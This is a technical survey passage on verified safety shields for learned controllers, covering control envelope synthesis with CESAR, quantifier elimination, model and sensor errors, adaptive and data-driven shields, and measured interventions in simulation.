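The symbol ∩ marks a choice by the controller. The word "move" stands for the train's equations of motion, which run for as long as the environment likes, up to T seconds. The star lets the environment repeat the turn any number of times. The square brackets mean that the controller has a strategy that guarantees the statement after them. The condition for accelerating covers a single turn:

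[accelerate; move] I

This solution allows acceleration exactly when accelerating for one turn is certain to leave the train in I. Kabra and colleagues prove that it is optimal, meaning that no other safe solution with the same actions has a larger invariant or, with the same invariant, allows an action more often. Papers on this logic call the players Angel and Demon. The controller is Demon in the CESAR paper but Angel in its successors.

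### Why a shield cannot use the formula directly

A shield evaluating this formula while the train is moving would have to solve a game with no limit on the number of turns. Working through the turns in advance may never finish either.

The small system shows why if its commands cannot exceed 0.1 in either direction. The best command always pushes x toward zero at full strength. With it, the controller can keep |x| ≤ 1 for one step from |x| ≤ 0.917, for two steps from |x| ≤ 0.847, and for ten steps from |x| ≤ 0.581. These bounds approach 0.5 but never reach it, and the controller can keep the system safe forever only from |x| ≤ 0.5.

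CESAR therefore replaces the game with a simpler one that is at least as hard for the controller to win. If the controller can win the simpler game from a given state, it can also win the original from that state, so the simplification can make the invariant too small but never unsafe.

### One action forever

In the simplest version, the controller picks one action and repeats it forever. Choosing to brake at every turn has the same effect as choosing to brake once and letting the train run with the brakes on, so the formula doesn't need to include the repetition.

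After t seconds of braking, the train's speed is v − Bt, and it has moved vt − Bt²/2. It stops when t = v/B, after a distance of v²/2B. The invariant is therefore

e − p > v²/2B.

If the train accelerates for the full T seconds instead, it moves vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It must still have room to stop from that speed, so the condition for accelerating is

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

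If A = 0.5 meters per second squared, B = 1 meter per second squared and T = 1 second, a train moving at 20 meters per second needs more than 200 meters to satisfy the invariant. Accelerating for one second would move it 20.25 meters and raise its speed to 20.5 meters per second, and it would then need 210.125 meters to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if more than 230.375 meters remain. With 215 meters left, the shield would replace a command to accelerate with one to brake.

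If wet rails halved the braking rate, the same formulas would give 400 and 440.5 meters. An engineer can also set A to the acceleration that a network requests. A request for 0.2 meters per second squared needs 224.12 meters, so with 225 meters left, the shield could allow it but would have to block a request for 0.5.

The best single action can depend on the state. In another test problem, a sled slides toward a wall and can swerve left or right, moving sideways as fast as it moves forward. Suppose the wall is 3 meters ahead and extends 2 meters to each side of the center line. The sled can get around either end if it starts half a meter right of center, but from 1.5 meters right of center it has to swerve right, because the left end is 3.5 meters away. CESAR's invariant includes every position from which at least one of the two actions works.

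### A limited number of switches

Some systems can stay safe only by changing actions. Kabra and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves at a constant speed V and can go only left or down. It travels left along a dead-end corridor. Just before the dead end, a second corridor opens downward and continues forever. Each corridor is 2R wide.

If the robot has to choose one action forever, it is safe only in the downward corridor. If it can switch actions once, it can also start in the first corridor, go left to the opening and then turn down. But it might not get a chance to act at the right moment. It can move as far as VT between chances, so it is certain to get one in front of the opening only if VT < 2R. (This inequality is backwards in the paper's prose but correct in its formula.) With R = 1 meter and V = 1 meter per second, a controller that acts at least once a second can always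 make the turn, but one that may wait three seconds could carry the robot past the opening and into the dead end.

CESAR adds one switch at a time until another switch no longer enlarges the invariant. For the corridor, a second switch does not enlarge it, and Kabra and colleagues prove that further switches cannot either. A power station in their tests needs two switches because it first stores enough energy, then delivers its quota, then returns to storing so that it never runs out.

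### Proving that no larger invariant exists

To check whether an invariant is too small, Kabra and colleagues try to show that the environment can force a failure from every state outside it. If they succeed, the invariant already contains every state from which the controller can stay safe.

The train's spare distance is e − p − v²/2B. Braking keeps it constant, because the distance the train travels equals the reduction in its stopping distance. Accelerating reduces the spare distance. A train with no spare distance can therefore never gain any, so it will reach e whatever the controller does.

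The general method compares two copies of the system. One copy always uses the action that seems safest, and the other may use any action. If the first copy never does worse on a chosen measure of safety, then whenever that action cannot keep the system safe from a given state, no other choice of actions can either.

The same reasoning applies to the small system with commands limited to 0.1. If |x| is above 0.5, the excess grows by at least a fifth at every step, so |x| eventually passes 1. A safe shield must therefore keep |x| at or below 0.5.

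These proofs apply only to the listed actions. If the train could also coast, a shield could allow coasting at 20 meters per second with more than 220 meters left. The train would travel 20 meters before the controller chose its next action, and would still have more than 200 meters left, which is enough to stop.

### Quantifier elimination

The derivation of the braking distance skipped a step. Safety requires that e − p > vt − Bt²/2 for every time t until the train stops. CESAR removes the "for every" using quantifier elimination, which turns a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent formula without them.

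For example, if a is not zero, "there exists a real x such that ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0. In the small system, suppose every command u satisfies |u| ≤ U. The set |x| ≤ c can be kept invariant if, for every x in it, some allowed command u keeps the next state in the set. Eliminating x and u from this condition leaves c ≤ 5U, which gives the bound of 0.5 found above when U = 0.1.

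For polynomial formulas, this procedure is exact and, unlike a search for sums of squares, always works in principle. Its drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1940s that elimination is always possible, but his method was too slow to use (*Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2*, 2025). Faroß and Sturm (2026), in *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination*, mention a 1954 report to the US Army that already discussed the problem's infeasibility. In 1975 George Collins introduced cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space of possible values into regions where each polynomial keeps the same sign. This decomposition is still the only complete method in practical use, according to Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025) in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination*.

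Its running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If it took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables, four variables would take 65,536 steps and six would take about 18 billion billion. Symbols such as A, B and T count as variables, so a formula that covers every train is harder to derive than one for a particular train.

CESAR keeps the problem manageable by simplifying formulas between steps. In one test, a car must steer around a single obstacle. An intermediate formula contained more than a dozen comparisons but meant only that the car is not at the obstacle. Once the software had simplified it, the next elimination took 70 milliseconds, and CESAR solved the whole problem in 26 seconds. Without simplification, it had not finished after 20 minutes.

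### When the equations have no polynomial solution

The train's position under constant braking is a polynomial in t, but many systems have more complicated motion. A falling parachutist's speed v changes at the rate g − rv², where g is gravitational acceleration and r measures air resistance. The exact solution contains a hyperbolic tangent, which quantifier elimination is not guaranteed to handle.

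For such systems, CESAR uses differential invariants, which are statements that stay true as the system moves. Software can prove them from the rates of change without solving the equations. For the parachutist, a tool called Pegasus finds that a speed that starts at or below the terminal velocity, √(g/r), stays at or below it. A parachutist who starts in that range is therefore safe if the terminal velocity is under the speed limit.

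This reasoning can exclude safe states. Suppose the terminal velocity is 5 meters per second with the parachute open and 50 without it, and the limit is 6. A person falling at 5.5 meters per second could open the parachute and slow down without reaching the limit, but the synthesized invariant excludes this state. It also requires a person falling at 1 meter per second to open the parachute at once, even if the next chance to do so is only a tenth of a second away.

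### Results on eight test problems

Kabra and colleagues ran CESAR on eight problems using a laptop. They checked each solution with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, and all eight passed. Engineers who rely on these solutions therefore do not have to trust CESAR's code.

| Problem | Synthesis | Checking | Proved optimal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
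| Train | 14 s | 9 s | yes | |
| Sled | 20 s | 8 s | yes | best action depends on the state |
| Car at a yellow light | 49 s | 44 s | yes | best action depends on the state |
| Parachute | 46 s | 8 s | no | no polynomial solution |
| Car steering around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | no | no polynomial solution |
| Coolant system | 49 s | 20 s | yes | needs switching |
| Corridor robot | 20 s | 8 s | yes | needs switching |
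| Power station | 26 s | 17 s | yes | needs switching |

Synthesis was automatic, but Kabra and colleagues tested optimality by hand. For the car steering around an obstacle, CESAR found the largest possible invariant, but the conditions it found for turning are too strict. They forbid a turn if the obstacle lies anywhere on the full circle the car would follow, even if the car could change direction long before reaching it.

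Some results are harder to read than the train's. The two conditions for the car at a yellow light are so long and repetitive that Kabra and colleagues introduce sixteen abbreviations to explain them. The power station problem uses fixed numbers for current, voltage and charging rate, so its solution applies to only one station. The experiments measured synthesis and did not test the shields with learned controllers.

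### Active opponents and endless switching

In CESAR, the environment controls only the timing. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to games in which the environment can also act, for example when a car ahead brakes suddenly. The software works backward from the goal and attaches to each step of the program a formula describing the states from which the controller can still win. At a loop, it guesses an invariant, derives the formulas inside the loop and then checks the guess.

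The software solved five problems that CESAR could not, taking between 21 and 233 seconds on each. The slowest to solve involved a vehicle that must keep moving around a square track forever. Another involved a surgical robot that must keep its tool behind a boundary by damping the surgeon's force. The robot's controller can choose any nonnegative damping factor, so the method is not limited to a short list of actions.

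The result for the highway problem is safe but cautious. Its invariant requires the following car to be behind the lead car and no faster, so it excludes a car that is 500 meters behind and going 21 meters per second while the lead car goes 20. If both cars can brake at 1 meter per second squared, the following car needs only 20.5 meters more than the lead car to stop.

Kabra and colleagues also generated 25 problems in which a quadcopter must fly around obstacles to a target, with numbers in place of the symbols. Their software solved 17 and timed out on the other eight. NYCS, a tool that describes safe regions with flat-sided shapes, solved all 25, but it must start again whenever a physical constant changes.

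### Language models that guess the conditions

Control envelopes are harder to derive for realistic trains than for the example above. *Verified Control Envelope Synthesis for Hybrid Systems* (Kabra, 2024) describes an envelope for the US Federal Railroad Administration's train model, which accounts for all the forces on a train. Researchers had to design that envelope by hand, and Kabra set it as a target for automatic synthesis.

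*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this target with a train that has air brakes and nonlinear resistance. The software still works backward through the game, but OpenAI's GPT-5 guesses the formulas that are hard to calculate, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 chooses whether to look for a more detailed proof or go back and change an earlier guess.

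With a budget of ten dollars per problem, this method solved four of five new problems, including the train, which took 41 minutes and $5.50. It used up the budget on the fifth, a nuclear plant's coolant system, before finding a solution. The 2025 software solved none of the five, although Kabra and colleagues think it could succeed with rules written for each problem.

In one of the solved problems, a forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above given minimums and can only add animals. The software derived a plan to raise both populations to the level at which births and deaths balance, along with the condition that both must start at or below that level.

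A correct proof does not guarantee that the software solved the problem the way the user wanted. A version without the initial planning step produced verified solutions to three problems, but one was not the solution the user had described.

### Compared with numerical templates

Symbolic conditions suit small systems whose physical constants vary. An engineer can read the train's braking distance from its formula, but a polynomial with 15 numerical coefficients is much harder to interpret. The optimality proofs are another advantage, since a numerical solver that returns a valid invariant usually doesn't show how much larger the invariant could have been.

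A formula can also help train the network. Mitsch describes converting such conditions into safety margins and adding them to the reward in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, so that the network learns to avoid interventions. For example, with 250 meters left, the train in the earlier calculation could accelerate with a margin of 19.625 meters. The margin shrinks before anything goes wrong, so the network can learn from it without crashing the train.

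Numerical templates can handle larger systems. CESAR's eight problems have at most four state variables each, not counting the clock, while Zhu and colleagues synthesized shields for systems with 16 and 18. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) combines the two approaches by calculating safe sets numerically and then proving them in a logic closely related to CESAR's.

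## Shields when the model of the system is wrong or incomplete

Every proof in the previous sections is about the equations in the dynamics model. If the real system behaves differently from the model, a shield with a correct proof can still let it become unsafe.

Suppose the small system actually follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u, while the shield still predicts with the factor 1.2. At x = 0.8, the network outputs 0.04. The shield predicts 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.04 = 1.00, which is on the edge of the trusted set |x| ≤ 1, so it lets the command through, and the system moves to 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.04 = 1.24, outside the set.

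The fallback controller would have kept the system safe. Under u = −0.7x, the true system obeys x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), so the state would have gone from 0.8 to 0.64. This controller keeps |x| ≤ 1 invariant for any growth factor from 1.2 to 1.7. The override rule can fail if the true factor is even slightly above 1.2, because the network can always choose a command whose predicted next state is exactly 1. If the current state is positive, the true next state is then above 1.

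An engineer who knows only that the factor lies between 1.2 and 1.5 can have the shield check both values. At x = 0.8, it then allows commands between −1.96 and −0.2, instead of between −1.96 and 0.04. The shield is less permissive but safe for every factor in the range. REVEL's worst-case models work in a similar way.

### Errors in the equations of motion

Zhu et al. and Shi et al. both use Euler's method to turn rates of change into time steps, which treats the rate as constant during each step. Suppose the small system's model came from a state that changes at the rate 0.2x + u, with steps of length 1. The rate rises as the state grows during a step, so the exact next state is about 1.221x + 1.107u. The command 0.04 at x = 0.8 then leads to 1.021 instead of the 1.00 given by Euler's method. Steps a tenth as long would reduce the error in each step about a hundredfold.

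Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems and mention Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the rate several times within each step. These methods make the proof harder because they substitute the equations into themselves. For the oscillator with its x³ term, the classical fourth-order method would raise the degree of the dynamics model from 3 to 81.

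Even an exact model of the system at each time step does not describe the motion between steps. For example, a vehicle at position 0.9 meters must not cross a line at 1 meter. It is moving toward the line at 1 meter per second while accelerating backward at 2 meters per second squared. After half a second it is at 1.15 meters, and after one second it is back at 0.9. A proof that covers only one-second steps would classify this motion as safe. CESAR's train conditions avoid the problem because they cover every moment until the train stops.

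Taylor approximation introduces a different error. A polynomial proof for the pendulum must replace sin η with a polynomial such as η − η³/6. At 20 degrees, this is off by about 0.01 percent. At 90 degrees, it gives 0.925 instead of 1, so the model makes gravity's pull 7.5 percent too weak. The linear approximation in Aegis replaces sin η with η, which makes the pull 2 percent too strong at 20 degrees and 57 percent too strong at 90. For a pendulum near upright, overstating the pull usually makes the proof more cautious. In other systems, a linear model can be wrong in either direction far from the point where the software measured it.

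### Disturbances, sensors and delays

Real systems also respond to things that the equations leave out, such as wind. Zhu and colleagues can allow for bounded disturbances in their proofs. They assume that engineers can estimate tight bounds during operation by fitting a normal distribution to measurements. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any bound taken from it will sometimes be too small. About 0.27 percent of disturbances, or 13 to 14 in a run of 5,000 steps, exceed a bound of three standard deviations. About three in 5 million exceed a bound of five standard deviations. A disturbance that exceeds the bound causes a failure only if the system is near the edge of the invariant.

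The shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state. If the true state is 0.9 but the sensor reads 0.8, the shield allows the command 0.04, and the system goes to 1.12. A margin fixes this when the sensor's error has a known limit. An error of up to 0.1 in the reading can change the prediction by up to 0.12, so the shield must require the predicted state to be within 0.88 of zero. The fallback controller uses the same faulty reading, but it still takes the system no further than 0.57 from zero.

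No safety margin is large enough to cover the error of a broken sensor. If the sensor always reads 0, the fallback controller always sends 0, and a system that starts at 0.5 becomes unsafe at the fourth step, just as it would with no controller. An attacker who feeds the shield false readings, for example by imitating GPS signals, can make the error exceed any margin. Engineers need a separate way to detect faulty or falsified readings.

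A delay between sending a command and its effect can also invalidate the proof. Suppose each command to the small system takes effect one step late. From x = 0.9, with no earlier command pending, the system moves to 1.08 before the fallback controller's command takes effect, so |x| ≤ 1 is no longer an invariant. If the delay is known and constant, the shield can correct for it by replacing x with the predicted next state, 1.2x + v, where v is the pending command, in both its override rule and its fallback controller. If the delay varies unpredictably, the shield also needs a margin.

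### What a test of an inferred model can show

Aegis infers linear models from a simulator, and the main evidence for these models is indirect. The complete shields of Shi and colleagues allowed no unsafe runs in simulated tests, which tested the inferred model, the repaired controller and the tuned threshold together. The tests show that errors in the model did no harm in those runs, but the model could still be inaccurate in states that the runs did not reach. Simulated tests also cannot reveal errors that the simulator and the model share.

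The number of runs also limits what a test can find. If an event occurs in a fraction r of runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. For a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 runs all miss it is 37 percent. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this problem for dynamics models that a language model writes as programs. Engineers accept such a model if it reproduces a sample of recorded runs, but the sample may not include a rare event.

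In one test system, a cart moves along a line with a wall. With the wall in its farthest position, a randomly driven cart hit it in only 0.24 percent of runs, so a sample of 100 runs would include no collisions 79 percent of the time. In the tests with the cart and a pendulum, whenever the sample did not include the obstacle, the language model wrote a program without it, and the program passed the acceptance test. A planner using a model without the wall then drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because that model predicted a large reward on the other side.

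This matters for shields because a learned controller also pursues reward. It may head for exactly the places that random tests rarely visit.

### Synthesizing a new shield after a change

When engineers know how a system has changed, they can run the synthesis again. Zhu and colleagues kept their trained networks and synthesized new shields from the changed equations after lengthening the pole in a cart-pole system, where a moving cart balances a pole, and after making a pendulum heavier. A heavier pendulum falls just as fast but responds less to the same push, so the old model overestimates the effect of each command. In their experience, finding a new program and proof is much easier than training a new network, which can require carefully adjusting the training settings or even the network's structure.

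How much of the shield must change depends on the system. If the small system's growth factor rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the fallback controller u = −0.7x can stay, and only the prediction needs updating. At a factor of 1.8, that controller would let the state grow by 10 percent per step, so the search would have to find a new θ between −2.8 and −0.8.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to notice the change and measure it. Until the new shield is ready, the old one keeps using the wrong equations.

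### Bounds that tighten during operation

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid repeating the proof by leaving some numbers unspecified until the system is running. An expert writes the shield's formulas and proves them safe for every value those numbers could take. Software then sets the numbers from measurements.

Their train has brakes and motors that do not respond exactly as commanded. When the controller asks for an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The blanks are a lower and an upper bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to slow at a rate of at least

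(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

This replaces B in the formula for the braking distance. The table uses invented bounds to show the effect of tightening them for a train moving at 20 meters per second, with B = 1 meter per second squared. The last column is the distance the train needs to stop if it coasts for one second before it can brake.

| Lower bound on θ | Upper bound on φ | Guaranteed braking rate | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to coast first |
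|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 285.7 m | 308.6 m |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 215.1 m | 235.5 m |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 m | 220 m |

With 250 meters left, the first shield would not allow a train to be moving this fast, but the second would let it coast. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds can only enlarge the invariant, so a trusted state stays trusted when new information arrives.

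To estimate θ, the software compares the accelerations measured under two different commands. If a command of −0.5 produces −0.45 and a command of 0.5 produces 0.50, the constant φ cancels out when the software subtracts one acceleration from the other, and dividing the result by the difference in command gives an estimate of 0.95.

Each measurement contains random error, so the software needs a margin. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the designer accepts a one-in-ten-million chance that the bound is wrong. With this single pair of measurements, the lower bound is 0.74 below the estimate, which is too loose to be useful. Averaging 100 separate pairs reduces the margin to 0.07.

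Every new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within this budget. When the budget runs out, the software can no longer use noisy measurements to tighten the bounds, but the shield continues to work.

For the proof to hold, the software must choose which measurements to use without knowing their values. If it took 20 independent measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of giving a wrong bound, and kept only the most favorable, the chance of a wrong bound would be 64 percent. The software also cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle, because the result may already have influenced where the train went.

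In a second version of the train example, the track's slope is unknown, and the expert supplies a limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per meter. Adding 10k to a measurement taken 10 meters away then gives a bound at the train's current position. Averaging many measurements reduces the random error but brings in more distant ones. Feng and colleagues let a learned policy decide how to weight the measurements and when to use the safety budget. A poor decision can make the shield more restrictive, but the probability of failure stays within the budget.

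They tested the method on four tasks:

- **Hill train.** A train carries goods up and down the same hill repeatedly.
- **Varied tracks.** A train must adapt to a new track in each episode. They tested this with irregular tracks and accurate sensors, and with smoother tracks and noisier sensors.
- **River crossing.** A robot with a lamp must find a bridge at night.
- **Aircraft.** A plane must avoid another aircraft, which may or may not be following the rules of a collision avoidance system.

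The table gives average scores after training (higher is better) and the average number of crashes while training without a shield. Neither shield allowed any crashes.

| Task | Score without shield | Score with adaptive shield | Score with fixed bounds | Crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Varied tracks, irregular | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Varied tracks, smoother | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
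| River crossing | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Fixed bounds reduced performance a lot. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the loss on the hill train, most of it on the varied tracks and with the aircraft, and all of it at the river. The difference was greatest at the river, where the shield with fixed bounds did not use the robot's observations of the bridge, and the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. On the varied tracks, the learned policy for using measurements did at least as well as the best handwritten one.

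The shields added at most 15 percent to the training time. Of the 32 statements, 27 could be proved with little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The guarantee still depends on the equations having the right form. If the brakes weaken as they heat up, θ is not constant, and a bound from earlier measurements may no longer hold. The expert also has to know how the sensor errors are distributed.

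### Learning the motion from data

When nobody can describe a system's dynamics with equations that have only a few unknowns, software can learn more of the dynamics from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, the kind of statistical model that Aegis uses to tune its threshold, to predict how each state variable will change and how uncertain each prediction is.

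Before allowing a command, the shield predicts what would happen if the network acted for one step and the fallback controller then took over for a fixed number of steps. For each step, it computes a region that should contain the state with high probability. It allows the command if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside a known invariant. The system may leave the invariant for a while, as long as the fallback controller can bring it back.

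In the small system, suppose the known invariant is only |x| ≤ 0.5, and the model predicts that a command will lead to 0.9. The fallback controller halves the state at each step, so it could soon return the system to the invariant. Whether the shield allows the command depends on the uncertainty in the prediction. If each check may be wrong once in 100,000 times, the region extends about 4.3 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper end is 0.985, which is safe. With 0.03, it is 1.03, so the shield would override the command.

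The probability of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. In Goodall's ten tests, the resulting guarantees ranged from 90 to 99 percent, and the measured safety rate at the end of training was 100 percent in all ten. Among the methods that were always safe, this one had the highest or joint-highest average score in seven tests. However, two of the other methods had access to the exact equations and ran without noise.

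The guarantee requires a fallback controller and an invariant from the start, which are most of what synthesis is supposed to find. It also requires the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates to be correct. Early in training they were not, and some violations occurred.

A test on a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables shows how much a shield depends on its invariant. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright and earned exactly the reward for doing so.

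### Learning the invariant as well

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the invariant itself from recorded transitions. Because the motion is uncertain, they look for a set in which the system can stay for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their software starts with the whole safe region. For each state, it estimates the probability of staying in the set and subtracts a margin for statistical error. It removes the states whose result is too low and repeats the process until no more states need to be removed.

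A set that looks good on one dataset may do so partly by chance, so Hashimoto and colleagues use one dataset to find the set and a second, independent dataset to certify it. Certifying each later enlargement of the shield requires fresh data.

The strength of the guarantee depends on N and ε. With N = 1 and ε = 0.01, the system has at least a 99 percent chance of staying in the set at each step. Over 100 steps, this guarantees only a 37 percent chance of never leaving.

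They tested the method on a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, using two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA. The table shows how many of the 30 training runs had no unsafe steps, and in how many the car reached the top at least once.

| Algorithm | Safe without shield | Safe with shield | Reached top without shield | Reached top with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
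| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The shield made every run safe. It probably hindered SARSA because the car needs to build up speed near the edge of the safe region.

The theory assumes that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known functions of the state and command. The test used 108 such functions, but no finite sum of this kind can exactly reproduce the motion of this car, which is deterministic and has infinitely many possible next states. The theorem therefore does not cover the perfect safety record seen in the experiment. The method also needs a small initial shield, a finite list of commands and a grid over the states. The grid had 6,000 points for two state variables, and its size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

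### Allowing for events that the data may have missed

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) work with Markov decision processes, models in which each command leads to one of several next states with certain probabilities. They try each command many times in a simulator and use the results to compute, for each probability, an interval that contains the true value with high confidence.

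For example, if a command has not led to a crash in any trial, a single estimate of the crash probability would be zero. The upper end of a 95 percent interval of the type they use would be 31 percent after 10 trials, 0.37 percent after 1,000 and 0.018 percent after 20,000.

The shield uses the worst-case probabilities in these intervals. It tracks the remaining acceptable risk of violating the safety rule and allows only choices within that limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller the shield allows meets the required safety level, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also prove that, under further conditions, the best controller it allows comes close to the best safe controller as the intervals shrink.

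Sampling alone cannot rule out a transition that has not yet occurred. The method therefore requires either the set of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities. For instance, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 percent, enough trials without a crash make it very unlikely that a crash is possible.

Shields based on intervals were tested on a media streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 trials per state and command. They met the required safety level whenever the software could build them. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of that level with small and medium samples. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

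Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests could easily miss rare failures. A controller that fails once in 100 episodes has an 86 percent chance of completing 15 without a failure. The method also tries every command in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine.

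## Measured safety, running cost and needless interventions

The main measurements of synthesized shields come from two sets of simulations. Zhu and colleagues tested their polynomial shields on 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables. Shi and colleagues later compared Aegis with this method on eight systems with 2 to 7 state variables. Both groups ran each system 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time, with and without a shield, and counted how often the system became unsafe.

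In the 2019 experiment, the networks failed on eight of the 15 systems. The other seven, which include a satellite, a DC motor and a data center's cooling, stayed safe without a shield, and their shields never intervened when added. Results from those seven systems can therefore show the overhead of running a shield, but not whether it prevents failures.

The table gives selected results. Zhu and colleagues measured overhead as a percentage of the unshielded running time, while Shi and colleagues measured it in seconds.

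| Experiment and shield | System | Unsafe runs without shield | Unsafe runs with shield | Interventions | Overhead | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, polynomial | Satellite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% | 160 s |
| | Quadcopter | 182 | 0 | 185 | 6.4% | 67 s |
| | Pendulum, 23° limit | 60 | 0 | 65 | 9.7% | 1,107 s |
| | Cart-pole | 47 | 0 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 998 s |
| | Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 0 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1,217 s |
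| | Oscillator with filter | 371 | 0 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 618 s |
| Comparison, polynomial | Quadcopter | 182 | 0 | 296 | 1.38 s | 28 s |
| | Pendulum, 30° limit | 41 | 0 | 50 | 2.07 s | 439 s |
| | Cart-pole | 47 | 0 | 1,941 | 2.81 s | 395 s |
| | Average of all eight | 79 | 0 | 473 | 2.76 s | 337 s |
| Comparison, Aegis | Quadcopter | 182 | 0 | 232 | 0.60 s | 14 s |
| | Pendulum, 30° limit | 41 | 0 | 45 | 0.71 s | 85 s |
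| | Cart-pole | 47 | 0 | 1,133 | 1.31 s | 118 s |
| | Average of all eight | 79 | 0 | 313 | 1.28 s | 112 s |

### What zero failures in 1,000 runs shows

A shield that fails in 0.3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a failure, and a shield that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a shield completes 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. For any large number of runs without a failure, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

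Each run in the 2019 experiment simulates 50 seconds of operation. A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean one failure in about 330 runs, or one every four and a half hours of simulated operation. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

Counting 5 million safe steps instead of 1,000 safe runs would overstate the evidence, because Shi and colleagues' shielded systems settled in about 24 steps on average, and most of each 5,000-step run therefore tests a system already at rest. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. If all ten repetitions used new runs and had no failures, the upper limit on each system's failure rate falls to 0.03 percent. But each repetition may have produced a different shield, in which case this limit applies to the synthesis method rather than to any one shield.

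These limits matter more for Aegis than for the polynomial shields, because no proof covers its threshold. The software also chose that threshold for its performance in simulation, so a valid limit requires new runs.

The limit applies only to the network tested and to starting states drawn in the same way. Suppose a shield for the small system failed only from starts within 0.0005 of 0.5 or −0.5. About one random start in 1,000 would land there, so a test with random starts could easily miss the failure, but a single run from 0.5 would reveal it.

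A deliberate search for bad cases can find much worse results than random testing does. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports such a search for learned controllers that manage computer networks. One controller, Sage, had an average performance gap of 1.7 percent under normal conditions, 41 percent under random test conditions and 64 percent under the conditions the search found. These figures measure performance, not safety, but random tests could also miss a shield's worst cases.

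### Which interventions were needless

The oscillator had by far the most interventions, at about 94 per run. Its controller must keep a filtered signal below a threshold, and under the network's control the signal often hovered around that limit. Although 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, about 24,000 were needless.

In the platoon of eight cars, the shield intervened 27 times for every unsafe run of the unshielded network, and Zhu and colleagues report that the state was unsafe each time. After one correction, the network often chose another unsafe command at the next step, so the shield had to correct it several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Comparing interventions with failures can therefore make a shield look much less permissive than it is.

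On the pendulum with the 23-degree limit, the shield intervened only 65 times to prevent 60 failures. When Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier without retraining its network, the network failed 77 times, but the new shield intervened 8,748 times. They don't report how many of these interventions were necessary. This test also used a larger network, so the extra weight may not explain the whole increase.

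In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the share of necessary interventions, meaning those that prevent a violation, was on average 10.2 percent higher for Aegis than for the polynomial shields. However, a necessary intervention can still come earlier than it has to. If the network in the small system always outputs 0 and the state starts at 0.5, a shield with the trusted set |x| ≤ 0.7 intervenes at the second step, and one with |x| ≤ 1 intervenes at the fourth. Both prevent the same failure, but the first shield intervenes two steps earlier than it needs to.

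Aegis intervened fewer times than the polynomial shields on all eight systems. The largest percentage reduction was for one of the self-driving cars, where interventions fell from 292 to 139. For the platoon of four cars, they fell only from 18 to 17. One cart-pole system accounts for almost two-thirds of the total reduction across the eight systems.

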